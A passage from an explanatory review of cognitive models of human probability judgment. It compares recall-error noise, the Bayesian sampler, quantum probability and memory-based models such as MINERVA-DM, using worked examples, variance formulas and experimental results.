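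Random error would produce both mistakes. With a single error rate, the average estimate for "A and B" cannot exceed the average for A. But individual estimates scatter around those averages, so when the averages are close, the estimate for "A and B" will often be the higher one. This happens most when A is improbable and B is probable, because then "A and B" can be almost as probable as A. Experiments have found this pattern. The same reasoning applies to "or", because P(A or B) − P(B) always equals P(A) − P(A and B).

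If the two averages are equal, the two estimates are equally likely to be higher, so the model with a single error rate cannot produce fallacy rates above 50%. Costello and Watts argue that most rates above 50% come from confusing questions. In experiments that use bets, or that offer "A and not B" as a separate option, the rate usually falls to between 10% and 50%. But *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites work by Fisk and Pidgeon in which the rate reached 85% for some conjunctions and was only 10% for others.

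They explained the high rates of the conjunction fallacy by the extra error for compound events. Suppose the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05 and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.04. If d is 0.10 for both, the average estimates are 0.140 and 0.132, so fewer than half of people should commit the fallacy. If d is 0.05 higher for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 0.178, and more than half should commit it.

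The results for the 12 pairs in the first weather experiment matched this account's predictions. In four pairs, the average estimate for "A and B" was lower than the average for the less probable event, and the fallacy rate was between 37% and 49%. In the other eight, the average for "A and B" was higher, and the rate was between 51% and 66%. This is modest support, because any theory in which answers scatter evenly around their averages predicts the same thing.

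The sizes of the averages are more informative. The average estimate was 0.24 for sleety weather and 0.37 for cloudy and sleety weather. In the model, the estimate for a conjunction can exceed the estimate for one of its parts by at most Δd, so Δd must be at least 0.13. The average for a compound event cannot fall below d + Δd, and the average for sunny and sleety weather was 0.18, so d + Δd is at most 0.18 and d is at most 0.05. In the second experiment, where students from the same school judged the same sort of weather, Z5 required d + Δd to be about 0.24. It is hard to find a pair of rates that fits both experiments.

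Costello and Watts also estimated d for each student in the second experiment from that student's Z values. Students with a higher estimated d committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57) and more disjunction fallacies (0.43). Part of this relation is built in, because a student who gives high estimates for "A and B" relative to A will have a high Z3 and will also commit the conjunction fallacy often, whatever the reason for the high estimates. Estimating each student's noise from a separate task, such as answering the same question twice, would give a cleaner test.

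### Is there enough variation?

The first weather experiment allows a rough check on the amount of noise. Under the model, X averages 0 for every person and pair, so its standard deviation of 27.1 points comes entirely from noise. If the four estimates in X have independent errors of the same size, each has a standard deviation of about 13.6 points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 19 points. The average estimate for cold and windy weather was 8 points below the average for windy weather, which with that much noise implies a fallacy rate of about 34%. The observed rate was 40%. For cloudy and sleety weather, the calculation gives 75%, and the observed rate was 66%.

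That much scatter implies that people consult few memories. In the 2014 version of the model, a person reads the flags of all m remembered episodes, and the variance of the estimate is d(1 − d)/m for every event. With m = 100 and d = 0.25, the values Costello and Watts used in their simulations, the standard deviation of one estimate is only 4.3 points. It is 13.6 points when m is about ten.

Howe measured the variation in people's judgments directly in a doctoral thesis, *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020), which reports four experiments. The variation was easily large enough to account for both the conjunction and disjunction fallacies, and its level reliably predicted how often they occurred. It also followed the binomial pattern of sampling noise described in the first section, which fits the later version of the model, in which people sample their memories,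 but not the 2014 version, in which the variance is constant.

Howe's findings strengthen the case that noise causes the two fallacies. They are less directly relevant to subadditivity and conservatism, because sampling noise alone does not bias the average estimates.

### A rule of thumb that passes the same tests

In 2016, Nilsson, Juslin and Winman objected that a heuristic predicts the same cancellation. In their account, people judge "A and B" by taking a weighted average of their estimates for A and B, with more weight on the lower one. They judge "A or B" in the same way but with more weight on the higher one. If A is the less probable event and β is the larger weight,

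estimate for "A and B" = βP(A) + (1 − β)P(B),
estimate for "A or B" = βP(B) + (1 − β)P(A).

The conjunction and disjunction estimates sum to P(A) + P(B), so X is 0. For example, if someone estimates 0.20 for rain and 0.24 for a dark morning, a β of 0.75 gives 0.21 for rain and a dark morning together and 0.23 for at least one of them. Each pair of estimates sums to 0.44. Y is also 0 by similar algebra, so Z1 to Z4 are again equal and Z5 and Z6 are twice as large. A person who follows this rule passes all eight tests, even though almost every conjunction estimate violates probability theory.

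Costello and Watts accept that averaging predicts 0 for the addition rule, but argue that it gets the conjunction fallacy wrong. A weighted average of two different numbers always lies between them, so the estimate for "A and B" would always be higher than the estimate for the less probable event. Nilsson and colleagues add random noise, which sometimes pushes the estimate for the conjunction below that of the less probable event, but noise that is equally likely to go either way cannot bring the fallacy rate under 50%. The 10% rates that Fisk and Pidgeon found are therefore a serious problem for averaging. Another is that people's average estimate for cold and windy weather was 0.64, which is lower than their average estimates for both cold weather (0.74) and windy weather (0.72).

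The averaging account also predicts that noisier people should commit fewer fallacies, because noise removes fallacies that would otherwise always occur, whereas the model of Costello and Watts predicts that they should commit more. Howe's results favor Costello and Watts's prediction, and they don't depend on the Z values that make the earlier correlations hard to interpret.

Nilsson, Juslin and Winman still weaken the original argument. Costello and Watts argued that no heuristic could produce the cancellation without embodying probability theory, but averaging produces it by simple arithmetic. The evidence against averaging comes from fallacy rates, not from the identities.

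### Does the added detail need support?

In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) challenged the explanation of the conjunction fallacy. They pointed to experiments suggesting that the fallacy depends on inductive confirmation, which is how much the available evidence raises the probability of the added detail. For example, Linda's description makes it much more likely that she is a feminist, whatever her job is.

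A detail can be probable even if the description does not confirm it. Linda probably owns an umbrella, for example, but her description does not make that more likely. In the noise model, the fallacy depends on how close the probability of "A and B" is to that of A, so a probable detail should produce it about as often as a confirmed one. But Costello and colleagues report that Tentori, Crupi and Russo found in 2013 that strongly confirmed details led to more fallacies than details that were merely much more probable than the other part of the conjunction.

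Costello and Watts replied that the model can reproduce these results for a range of reasonable values of d and Δd, and that other experiments contradict the confirmation account. The first point is fairly weak, because a model with two adjustable rates can fit many patterns without having predicted them. But the confirmation account has a narrower scope. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) write in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* that it works well for conjunctions but is difficult to extend to disjunctions and conditional probabilities. It also doesn't obviously explain why estimates for the parts of a whole add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

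Crupi and Tentori also questioned the word "rational", since people's judgments are systematically biased even if noise fully explains the bias. Costello and Watts do not deny this. They claim that a rational process of counting can give biased answers when it is noisy, so the disagreement is partly about whether "rational" describes the process or the answers. The bettor in the first section would have lost 0.10 whatever the weather, regardless of what caused the bias.

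### Quantum probability

In 2011, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, that people's judgments follow quantum theory's rules for calculating probabilities instead of the usual ones. Their model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a line through the arrow's base. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that line, which is cos²θ when the angle between them is θ.

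Suppose the line for "feminist" lies 30° from the arrow that represents Linda, and the line for "bank teller" lies 45° further on, at 75°. The probability of "bank teller" judged alone is cos²75°, or about 0.07. A person who considers "feminist" first projects the arrow onto that line, with a probability of cos²30° = 0.75, and then onto the line for "bank teller", with a probability of cos²45° = 0.50. The probability of both is 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.38, so the conjunction is more probable than "bank teller" alone. The opposite order gives a different probability.

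This happens only for events that a person cannot consider together, which the theory calls incompatible. Compatible events, such as familiar kinds of weather, obey ordinary probability theory. The quantum model therefore predicts few conjunction fallacies for the weather pairs and a value of 0 for every Z. For incompatible events, it allows some Z values to differ from 0, but then one of Z1 and Z3, or of Z2 and Z4, must be positive and the other negative. It always predicts 0 for Z5.

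Costello and colleagues checked the nine pairs in the second weather experiment. All 45 averages for Z1 to Z5 were positive, and each differed significantly from 0. The averages for Z5, which every version of the quantum model predicts to be 0, were about twice as large as the others.

They then looked for cases where the two models make different predictions about the conjunction fallacy. In the quantum model, people consider a cause before its effect, so they should judge "A and B" more probable than the effect but not more probable than the cause. Nineteen students judged five cause-and-effect pairs, such as a rise in Irish cigarette taxes in October 2014 and a fall in smoking in 2015. The fallacy rate was 33.7% relative to the causes and 29.7% relative to the effects, with no reliable difference. The sample is small for comparing the two rates, but the result for the sums is clearer,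 because every combination again had a positive average, between 0.22 and 0.48 for Z1 to Z4.

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the quantum approach explains why the order of two questions can affect people's answers, and that one exact relation it predicts holds very reliably in studies of this effect. Tentori and Crupi (2013) argue in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy* that existing findings either contradict the approach or give it only limited support.

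Huang and colleagues accept that the 2011 model cannot explain the violated identities. Their replacement, the Quantum Sequential Sampler, allows a mixture of ordinary and quantum probability. It also assumes that people draw samples one at a time until they are ready to respond, so the number they give can differ from the underlying probability. Huang and colleagues tested the model on many more judgments than earlier studies had used, with 78 from each person about three events and their combinations.

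Huang and colleagues also object that, under the noise model, people should give a sizable probability even to a flying cat made of cheese outside the house, though the occasional deliberate checks that Costello and Watts allow for could prevent this. Conjunctions with a probability above one half are a harder case, because the extra error for compound events then lowers their estimates. The model therefore cannot produce fallacy rates above 50% for them, although scatter can still cause some fallacies. Huang and colleagues also think it would be wasteful for people to draw one sample of memories to judge A and a new one to judge "A and B".

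Huang and Busemeyer compared the Quantum Sequential Sampler with the noise model and the Bayesian sampler on a series of identities, using what they describe as the largest set of probability judgments to date. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, violated the identities less. The Quantum Sequential Sampler captured this trend best, though they also found limitations in the model. This trend would be expected if careful people make fewer errors or check their answers more often, so it does not by itself favor quantum rules over noise.

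In their large experiment, Huang and colleagues also found that people generally overestimated probabilities. Equal rates of misreading cannot produce this, but it can happen if people wrongly count non-instances more often than they miss instances. X would still average 0, because the constant added to each estimate would still cancel.

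## Is the pull caused by misreading memories or by adjusting for a small sample?

Any constant pull toward a fixed target passes the tests in the previous section, whatever its cause. Misreading memories would produce such a pull, but so would adjusting for a small sample. In Zhu and colleagues' Bayesian sampler model, people count their instances correctly, then move the estimate toward one half because they have recalled only a few. The two explanations predict the same average estimate for most questions, but they differ on conditional probabilities (how likely A is if B is true) and on how much a person's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

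### Adding imaginary cases

In the Bayesian sampler, a person draws N instances from memory or imagination, counts the S that fit, and reports

(S + β)/(N + 2β).

With β = 1, this is the rule from the coconut game, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample. β need not be a whole number. It reflects what the person expects probabilities to be like before drawing a sample. A β below 1 suits someone who expects most events to be either very rare or very common, and it adjusts the count less. As β approaches 0, the rule becomes plain counting, which therefore amounts to assuming that every event either always happens or never does.

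In the example of 100 winter days, 10 of them snowy, setting N = 8 and β = 1 makes the answer (S + 1)/10. About 43% of samples contain no snowy day and give an answer of 0.10, 38% contain one and give 0.20, and most of the others give 0.30. The average answer is 0.18, the same as for someone who misreads one memory in ten.

The match holds for every event. If P is the true proportion, S averages NP, so

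average estimate = (NP + β)/(N + 2β) = [N/(N + 2β)]P + β/(N + 2β).

If d = β/(N + 2β), the factor in front of P is 1 − 2d and the average estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d, the same as the recall-error formula. Conservatism, binary complementarity and an excess of (n − 1)d for n parts therefore follow as before, even if no memories are misread.

However, d means something different in each account. If people misread memories, d is their misreading rate, which should not fall when they consult more memories. If they adjust for a small sample, d shrinks as the sample grows. With β = 1, it is 0.10 for a sample of 8 memories and about 0.001 for 1,000. Anything that makes people consult more memories should therefore weaken the pull if they are adjusting, and leave it unchanged if they are misreading.

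The adjustment is also limited in size. Zhu and colleagues keep β between 0 and 1, so d can be at most 1/3, which requires β = 1 and a single draw. The 164% total for the heart attack patient requires d = 0.32, which means each physician would have recalled only about one patient. The results of Koehler's hardest flu experiment require d = 0.42, which is above the maximum.

Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer instances for events joined by "and" or "or", because each instance takes longer to check. If N falls from 8 to 4, d rises from 0.10 to 0.17. This increase has the same role as the extra error Δd in Costello and Watts's model. The smaller sample also explains why estimates of compound events vary more from one occasion to the next.

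### More accurate but less coherent

An adjusted estimate is wrong on average, so it needs something to recommend it. Adjusting reduces scatter. A count of 8 draws can land anywhere from 0 to 1, while the adjusted answer always lies between 0.10 and 0.90. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and for the adjusted estimate this is

(1 − 2d)²P(1 − P)/N + d²(1 − 2P)²,

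compared with P(1 − P)/N for plain counting. With N = 8 and β = 1, and with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.129 for the adjusted estimate and 0.144 for the plain count.

In this example, adjusting reduces the typical error when the true probability is between about 0.14 and 0.86 and increases it outside that range. For snow, with a true probability of 0.10, the typical error is 0.117 with the adjustment and 0.106 without it. A person who mostly judges rare events would therefore do better with a smaller β. Zhu and colleagues estimated a suitable β by combining data on how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" with the probabilities people assign to them. The best-fitting β was 0.27, because the phrases people use most tend to describe very low or very high probabilities. With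 8 draws, that β gives a d of only 0.03.

Adjusting for a small sample makes a person's answers less coherent. Suppose a person's 8 sampled days include 3 sunny, 2 cloudy but dry, 2 rainy and 1 snowy, and the person uses these same days for every question. Plain counting would give coherent answers. With β = 1, the answers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2, and wet weather gets 0.4 even though the answers for rain and snow sum to 0.5. Zhu and colleagues reply that people draw new instances for each question anyway, so their answers would rarely be coherent even if they only counted, and a little more incoherence does little harm.

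A person can hedge and still be coherent, which weakens that reply. The person could add half an imaginary day for each of the four kinds of weather. Rain would then get 2.5/10, snow 1.5/10 and wet weather 4/10, so the estimates for rain and snow would add up to the one for wet weather. Zhu and colleagues describe this option, known as a Dirichlet prior, and accept that the calculation is no more complex. They also accept that using one prior for every question implies inconsistent beliefs. Someone who considers every probability equally credible for "A and B", and also for "A but not B", cannot consistently do the same for A.

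They guess that people use one prior for all events because real questions aren't labeled as simple or compound. Knocking down a coconut could be a simple event, or it could be part of a compound event in which the coconut also survives the fall. With a single prior, people don't have to decide which it is. This is plausible, but it means that the Bayesian sampler is a useful shortcut and not what an ideal reasoner with a small sample would do.

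### Questions that begin with "if"

The two models differ on conditional probabilities. In Costello and Watts's account, a person who judges the chance of rain given a dark morning looks for remembered days that seem to have had dark mornings, then counts how many of them seem to have been rainy. The person can misread memories at both steps. In the Bayesian sampler, the person brings to mind only days with dark mornings, counts the rainy ones and adjusts the result as usual.

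In the 100-day example from the first section, misreading pulls the estimate further from the correct answer than adjusting for a small sample does. It rained on 16 of the 24 dark mornings, so the correct answer is 0.67. Someone who misreads one flag in ten counts 29.2 days as dark mornings on average, made up of 21.6 of the real ones and 7.6 of the other 76 days. About 14.8 of these 29.2 days seem rainy, so the estimate is 0.51. Someone who draws 8 dark mornings and adds the two imaginary cases gives an average estimate of 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.1, or 0.63.

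Costello and Watts had found a set of combinations that should still average 0 under their model. One comes from the rule that the chance of rain is made up of rain on dark mornings and rain on other mornings:

P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A) = 0.

Under misreading, the average estimate for "A given B" is the share of days that seem to be both A and B, divided by the share that seem to be B. Multiplying it by the average estimate for B gives the share that seem to be "A and B". In the same way, multiplying the average estimates for "A given not B" and "not B" gives the share that seem to be "A and not B". These two shares add up to the share that seem to be A, which is the average estimate for A, so the difference is 0 whatever the error rate.

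The Bayesian sampler instead gives an average of

d(1 − 2d) × [P(A given B) + P(A given not B) − 2P(A)].

This is 0 when the two events are unrelated, positive when two rare events tend to occur together, and negative when two common events do. For rain and dark mornings with d = 0.1, it is about 0.026, or 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Such a small difference is easy to miss, which may be why earlier experiments, whose event pairs were not chosen to distinguish the models, found values very close to 0.

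Zhu and colleagues therefore chose strongly associated events. They asked 59 people at the University of Warwick about two pairs of descriptions of English weather: icy and frosty, which are rare, and normal and typical, which are common. Each person answered 20 questions about each pair three times. The researchers then computed four combinations of this kind for each pair. For icy and frosty, all four were reliably above 0. For normal and typical, all four were below 0, three of them reliably. The Bayesian sampler predicts these signs.

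In their other experiment, 84 people judged cold and rainy weather and windy and cloudy weather, two pairs of events that are only mildly related. None of the eight combinations gave clear evidence of a difference from 0. Misreading predicts a value of 0, but the Bayesian sampler predicts values so close to 0 that the data cannot rule out either explanation.

The researchers also fitted both models, and a model of plain counting, to each person's average answers.

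| | Best fitted by the Bayesian sampler | Best fitted by recall error | Best fitted by plain counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly related events, 59 people | 40 | 18 | 1 |
| Mildly related events, 84 people | 52 | 32 | 0 |

A majority of about two to one in each group is evidence for the Bayesian sampler, but it isn't overwhelming if everyone uses the same process. The choice of words is also a concern, because "icy" and "frosty" are nearly synonyms and "normal or typical" can sound like one description given twice. But leaving out all the "or" questions hardly changed the shares (63% for the Bayesian sampler and 34% for recall error), and the four key combinations contain none.

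Fitting the models to every individual answer, instead of to averages, gave less clear results. The Bayesian sampler did better when the researchers limited samples to at most 17 instances. When they allowed larger samples, the two models did about equally well in the first group, and recall error fitted more people in the second. Zhu and colleagues suspect that rounding is partly responsible. Someone who always says 70 when the unrounded answer would vary from 65 to 70 gives steady, biased answers. Recall error produces such answers easily because its bias remains even in a large sample. The Bayesian sampler needs a large sample to give steady answers, which removes its bias.

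The conditional questions also provide little evidence about whether people misread memories. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a person could recall only dark mornings and then misread some of them while counting the rainy ones. This version of the recall-error model predicts the same averages as the Bayesian sampler for every question about a pair of events. The icy and frosty results therefore count mainly against one account of how people handle "if".

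### The scatter of repeated answers

If the averages are the same, the difference must lie in how answers vary around them. Let m now stand for a person's average estimate of an event. Under recall error with N sampled memories, each memory counts as an instance with probability m, so the estimate is a plain proportion and its variance is

m(1 − m)/N.

In the Bayesian sampler, the estimate is (1 − 2d) × S/N + d. Adding d moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the variance alone, while multiplying by 1 − 2d multiplies the variance by (1 − 2d)². The variance is therefore (1 − 2d)²P(1 − P)/N. Because P equals (m − d)/(1 − 2d), this can be written in terms of the average estimate:

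(m − d)(1 − d − m)/N = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N.

For the same average estimate, people's answers vary less if they adjust after counting than if they misread memories. The table shows the standard deviation of repeated answers for N = 8 and d = 0.1.

| True probability | Average estimate in both models | Standard deviation under recall error | Standard deviation in the Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
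| 0 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.136 | 0.085 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.167 | 0.130 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.177 | 0.141 |

The two explanations differ most for an event that never happened. A person who reads memories correctly but adjusts for a small sample will find no instances and answer 0.10 every time. A person who misreads one memory in ten will sometimes find none and sometimes one or two, so their answers will vary around an average of 0.10.

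Misreading instances never makes an estimate from a given sample more accurate than an error-free count would be. Zhu and colleagues suggest that evolution may have left some noise in recall because it has the same average effect as a sensible prior and so makes estimates more accurate. But the prior improves accuracy by reducing scatter, and misreading increases it. In the earlier example, the typical error was 0.144 for plain counting and 0.129 with the adjustment. The same calculation gives 0.167 for misreading.

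The two variance formulas lead to a simple test. Researchers ask people the same questions several times, compute the average m and the variance of the answers to each question, and plot the variance against m(1 − m). Both models predict a straight line with a slope of 1/N. The line passes through the origin under recall error, but has a negative intercept of −d(1 − d)/N in the Bayesian sampler. Like the combinations in the previous section, the test does not require knowing the true probabilities.

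Other kinds of noise do not easily produce an intercept below 0. Typing errors and misunderstandings add variance, which pushes the line up. A fixed amount of random error added to a finished estimate gives a nearly flat line above 0, as does the 2014 version of Costello and Watts's model, which has constant variance. The misreading rate does not affect the line, because misreading moves an event to a different point on the same curve.

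### A handful of memories

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues applied this test to the two Warwick experiments and to two new ones in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (2023). In the first new experiment, 69 people judged probabilities for weather pairs such as thundery and humid. In the other, 111 people judged probabilities for single future events, such as Joe Biden winning a second term or the United Kingdom holding an early election. Everyone answered each question three times.

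| Experiment | People | Estimated N | Estimated β | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy and frosty, normal and typical | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Cold and rainy, and other pairs | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Snowy and stormy, and other pairs | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The intercept was reliably below 0 in all four experiments, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The estimated values of β are also close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had derived from everyday language. Because their estimate came from entirely different data, the agreement is hard to explain as a coincidence.

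Three answers are very few for estimating a variance, so Sundh and colleagues checked the test by simulating 100 experiments with people who adjust and 100 with people who don't. There was a reliable negative intercept in every experiment with people who adjust and in none of the others. The test is much weaker for individuals, and only 76 of the 323 participants had a reliably non-zero intercept, though the simulations suggest that the test would often miss a real adjustment with so little data.

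Participants who seemed to draw fewer instances also had a higher d, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.54, as we would expect if they were adjusting for small samples. This is weaker evidence than the intercepts, because d and the estimated number of instances come from the same fitted line, and errors in fitting the line could create part of the correlation.

A rival explanation of the intercepts would have to account for why low answers are unusually consistent. Some participants may not have drawn new instances each time. A person who remembers answering 5% to a question about snow twenty minutes earlier may repeat that answer. If people do this more often for very rare or very common events, the line will start below 0 without any adjustment. Models that put noise on the logarithm of the odds can also produce the pattern, as Sundh and colleagues acknowledge, but only if the noise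 is large.

The estimated samples are small. Zhu and colleagues had earlier estimated medians of 10 and 48 instances for the two Warwick experiments by measuring how far a model's answers would have to shift to match people's. In simulations with known sample sizes, that method overestimated the number of instances by about 20 on average, while the new method was off by less than 1. Sundh and colleagues add that people in another study generated only 3.6 thoughts on average before deciding.

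Both models allow too few answers when the sample is small. With N = 3 and β = 0.3, the adjustment model can only give 0.08, 0.36, 0.64 or 0.92, whereas real people use the whole scale. With three draws, the recall-error model can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Under that model, a person who misreads one memory in ten would answer exactly 0 almost two thirds of the time for an event with a true probability of 0.05. Both models therefore need a further process that turns a count into a finer answer.

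### Memories that lead to other memories

In these formulas, N is the number of independent draws that would give the observed variance. Real memories tend to be linked. In a standard approximation, if successive memories have a correlation of ρ, a series of n memories carries as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 30 memories carry as much information as about 3 independent ones. People may therefore go through many more instances than the table suggests.

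*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, by Zhu and colleagues, builds this dependence into the model. In this model, people move from one possibility to a nearby one, with an occasional long jump, and then adjust the count with a prior as before. Most of the evidence for such a search comes from other tasks. Sanborn and colleagues describe experiments in which people tried to press a key every three seconds, hundreds of times in a row. The length of each interval depended on many earlier ones, and most changes between successive intervals were small while a few were very large. A search that runs several chains of linked samples and sometimes swaps between them reproduces both features.

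Sanborn and colleagues argue that noise comes mostly from the way the mind approximates calculations that are too hard to do exactly. They cite an experiment on combining several uncertain clues, in which about two thirds of people's departures from the best answer were random errors that arose while they combined the clues. This makes it more likely that probability judgments vary because of sampling, but it does not show whether people also misread what they sample.

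The newer model also lets the prior depend on how many possibilities a question brings to mind. If a person has M options in view and adds α imaginary cases to each, the estimate for one of them is

(S + α)/(N + Mα),

which pulls estimates toward 1/M. With N = 8 and α = 1, a person who considers all four kinds of winter weather together gives average estimates of 0.35, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.15, which sum to 1. Someone asked only about snow has two options in view, snow and no snow, and gives 0.18. One rule thus covers both the subadditivity of separate judgments and the pull toward an equal share when a question lists the options. It also implies that people who know little about a subject, and so have few instances to draw on, should be pulled more strongly.

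This breadth makes the theory attractive, but it is not by itself evidence against recall error, because Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's sorting model also predicts estimates pulled toward an equal share. The dice experiments described earlier are better evidence against recall error, because unequal rates of misreading could move the target below one half but could not move the peak of the variance.

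Researchers can now run such comparisons with samplr, a published software package by Castillo and colleagues. It includes the Bayesian sampler and its autocorrelated successor, and calculates the average and variance that the Bayesian sampler predicts for a given N and β. The more complex models have no practical formula for the probability of a particular set of answers, so Castillo and colleagues recommend simulating each model many times and seeing which one most often produces data like those observed. The result depends on which features of the data the researcher chooses to compare.

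### The same answers, the opposite verdict

Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalyzed the data from the two Warwick experiments and reached a different conclusion. Powell objected that Zhu and colleagues had fitted each participant separately, which makes the models look more complex than they are, and had then counted which model did better for more people. If the models describe something as basic as how memory works, everyone should presumably use the same process. Powell instead fitted all participants together, so that each person's data helped to improve the estimates for the others.

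Using average answers, Powell found that the Bayesian sampler handled "if" questions better than Costello and Watts's model, but could not tell whether people misread memories or adjust for a small sample. Powell then modeled each individual answer, allowing for rounding and for occasional answers that neither theory permits. In the model that best accounted for these data, people bring to mind only instances that meet the condition, as in the Bayesian sampler, and then misread some of them, as Costello and Watts propose.

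Two of Powell's criticisms apply to the variance test. First, Sundh and colleagues used the average of three answers in place of a person's underlying probability, and did not require these probabilities to be coherent with one another. Second, they did not check how often people gave answers that the Bayesian sampler rules out. Under that model, nobody should answer below d or above 1 − d, so someone with d = 0.08 should never say 3%.

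Powell's approach uses all the information in the answers, including those near 0 and 1, where the theories differ most. Its result, however, depends on how the researcher models rounding and stray answers. An answer of 3% can rule out the Bayesian sampler under one set of assumptions and be treated as an accidental response under another. The variance test needs fewer assumptions and has given the same result in four experiments, two of which Powell did not analyze. But it reduces each set of answers to an average and a variance, so it cannot detect an answer that should be impossible under one of the theories.

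Both processes could also be at work. Suppose a person misreads memories at rate r, counts them, and then adjusts the count by an amount a. Putting one formula inside the other gives a total pull D, where

1 − 2D = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2a).

The variance becomes [m(1 − m) − a(1 − a)]/N, which contains a but not r, so the variance test measures only the adjustment, however often the person misreads. Sundh and colleagues say this too, but they think misreading can contribute little beyond the adjustment, because earlier work with the recall-error model usually assumed a total of only about 0.1.

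The totals in the earlier sections leave more room for misreading than that. In Costello and Watts's second weather experiment, splitting an event added about 25 points to people's estimates, so D was about 0.25. Even with an adjustment of 0.08, the largest in the table above, people would have had to misread about one memory in five. If β is 0.3, an adjustment alone is too small to explain totals this large. Even a single draw gives only 0.3/1.6, or 0.19, and all three of Koehler's flu experiments needed at least 0.20. However, these comparisons involve different people and different questions, and β might well be higher for unfamiliar material such as invented flu strains. The family sizes needed a D of only about 0.12, and there an adjustment of 0.08 would leave only one misread memory in twenty.

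### Noise and adjustment without memory

Work on perception suggests that noise and adjustment may be parts of the same explanation. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) assume that the mind represents a probability by a noisy internal signal, and that the person makes the most sensible estimate given that signal and a prior. The noise alone doesn't push estimates up or down, but adjusting for it in the best way does. In data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots on a screen had a certain color, a model of this kind fitted better than the leading earlier account, which also puts the noise on a log-odds scale.

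To test whether the prior can change, Tong and colleagues also showed people dot displays whose proportions clustered around two values. The prior they inferred from people's estimates followed this new distribution, while the precision of the signal kept the same pattern, highest near 0 and 1. A fixed misreading rate would not adapt like this. But the participants were looking at dots, not recalling instances, so the result supports the idea of a flexible adjustment without showing that people apply one to their memories.

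Their analysis raises a problem for both memory models. Both give the bias as d(1 − 2P), which is largest when an event never happens or always does. The distortion that researchers usually find when people choose between lotteries with stated odds vanishes at 0 and 1, because people treat impossible outcomes as impossible and certain outcomes as certain. Dot judgments showed a related pattern. A version of the model with higher precision near 0 and 1 fitted them better than one with equal precision everywhere, which relies on a pull away from the ends of the scale. If the same is true of estimates from memory, a straight-line pull toward one half is only an approximation and should be least accurate for the rarest and most common events.

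## Does it matter how memory stores and retrieves the instances?

The models so far assume that a remembered day is either rainy or not, even if the person sometimes misreads it. Costello and Watts call this unrealistic, because most natural categories have unclear boundaries and remembered instances probably belong to them to varying degrees. They keep the assumption because a simple model makes clear predictions. Other psychologists have built models on theories of memory in which an event can partly match a question. These models explain some results that a fixed rate of misreading cannot. They also raise the possibility that estimates for the parts of an event are too high because people fail to think of the other parts.

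### Memories as lists of features

Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden (1999) applied a general model of memory, Hintzman's MINERVA 2, to judgments of likelihood. They called the result MINERVA-DM, where DM stands for decision making. MINERVA 2 was meant to explain how people recognize things and judge how often they have seen them. Its long-term memory holds only traces of single events, so something that happens ten times leaves ten traces.

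1. An event is a list of features, each coded as 1, −1 or 0. One can read these as "present", "absent" and "unknown or irrelevant". When the event enters memory, each feature has a probability L of entering the trace. If it does not, the trace has a 0 in that place.
2. A question is a list of the same kind, and the model compares it with every trace at once. To compare two lists, multiply them place by place, add up the products, and divide by the number of places where at least one list has something other than 0. The result is the similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.
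3. The cube of the similarity is the trace's activation.
4. The activations of all the traces add up to a total called the echo. The stronger the echo, the more common the event seems.

Tripp (2013) gives an example in a University of Warwick thesis. A person sees a bottle of milk twice, and its features are 1, 1, −1, 0. With L = 0.5, about half of the non-zero features enter memory, and the two traces are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, −1, 0. When the person sees the bottle again, the first trace matches it on one feature out of three, so its similarity is 1/3 and its activation, the cube of similarity, is 0.04. The second matches on two out of three, so its similarity is 2/3 and its activation is 0.30. The echo is about 0.33, but would have been 2 with perfect storage. Cubing gives close matches much more influence, so the second trace contributes eight times as much as the first although it is only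 twice as similar.

### Days that count more than once

An example with ten winter days shows how this produces subadditivity: four are sunny, three cloudy but dry, two rainy and one snowy. Each trace has six features. Three are the same for every day, such as the season and the town. The other three record whether there were clouds, whether there was precipitation and whether there was snow, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. A sunny day is therefore −1, −1, −1, a cloudy day is 1, −1, −1, a rainy day is 1, 1, −1 and a snowy day is 1, 1, 1. The example assumes that nothing is lost in storage.

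A rainy day and a snowy day agree on five features and disagree on one. Their similarity is (5 − 1)/6, or 2/3, and the activation is 0.30. So when the person asks themselves about snow, each rainy day counts as 0.30 of a snowy day. Dividing the echo by the number of traces gives an estimate, as in the equations in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment* (Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues, 2011).

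| Question | Activation of each sunny day | Each cloudy day | Each rainy day | Each snowy day | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cloudy but dry | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
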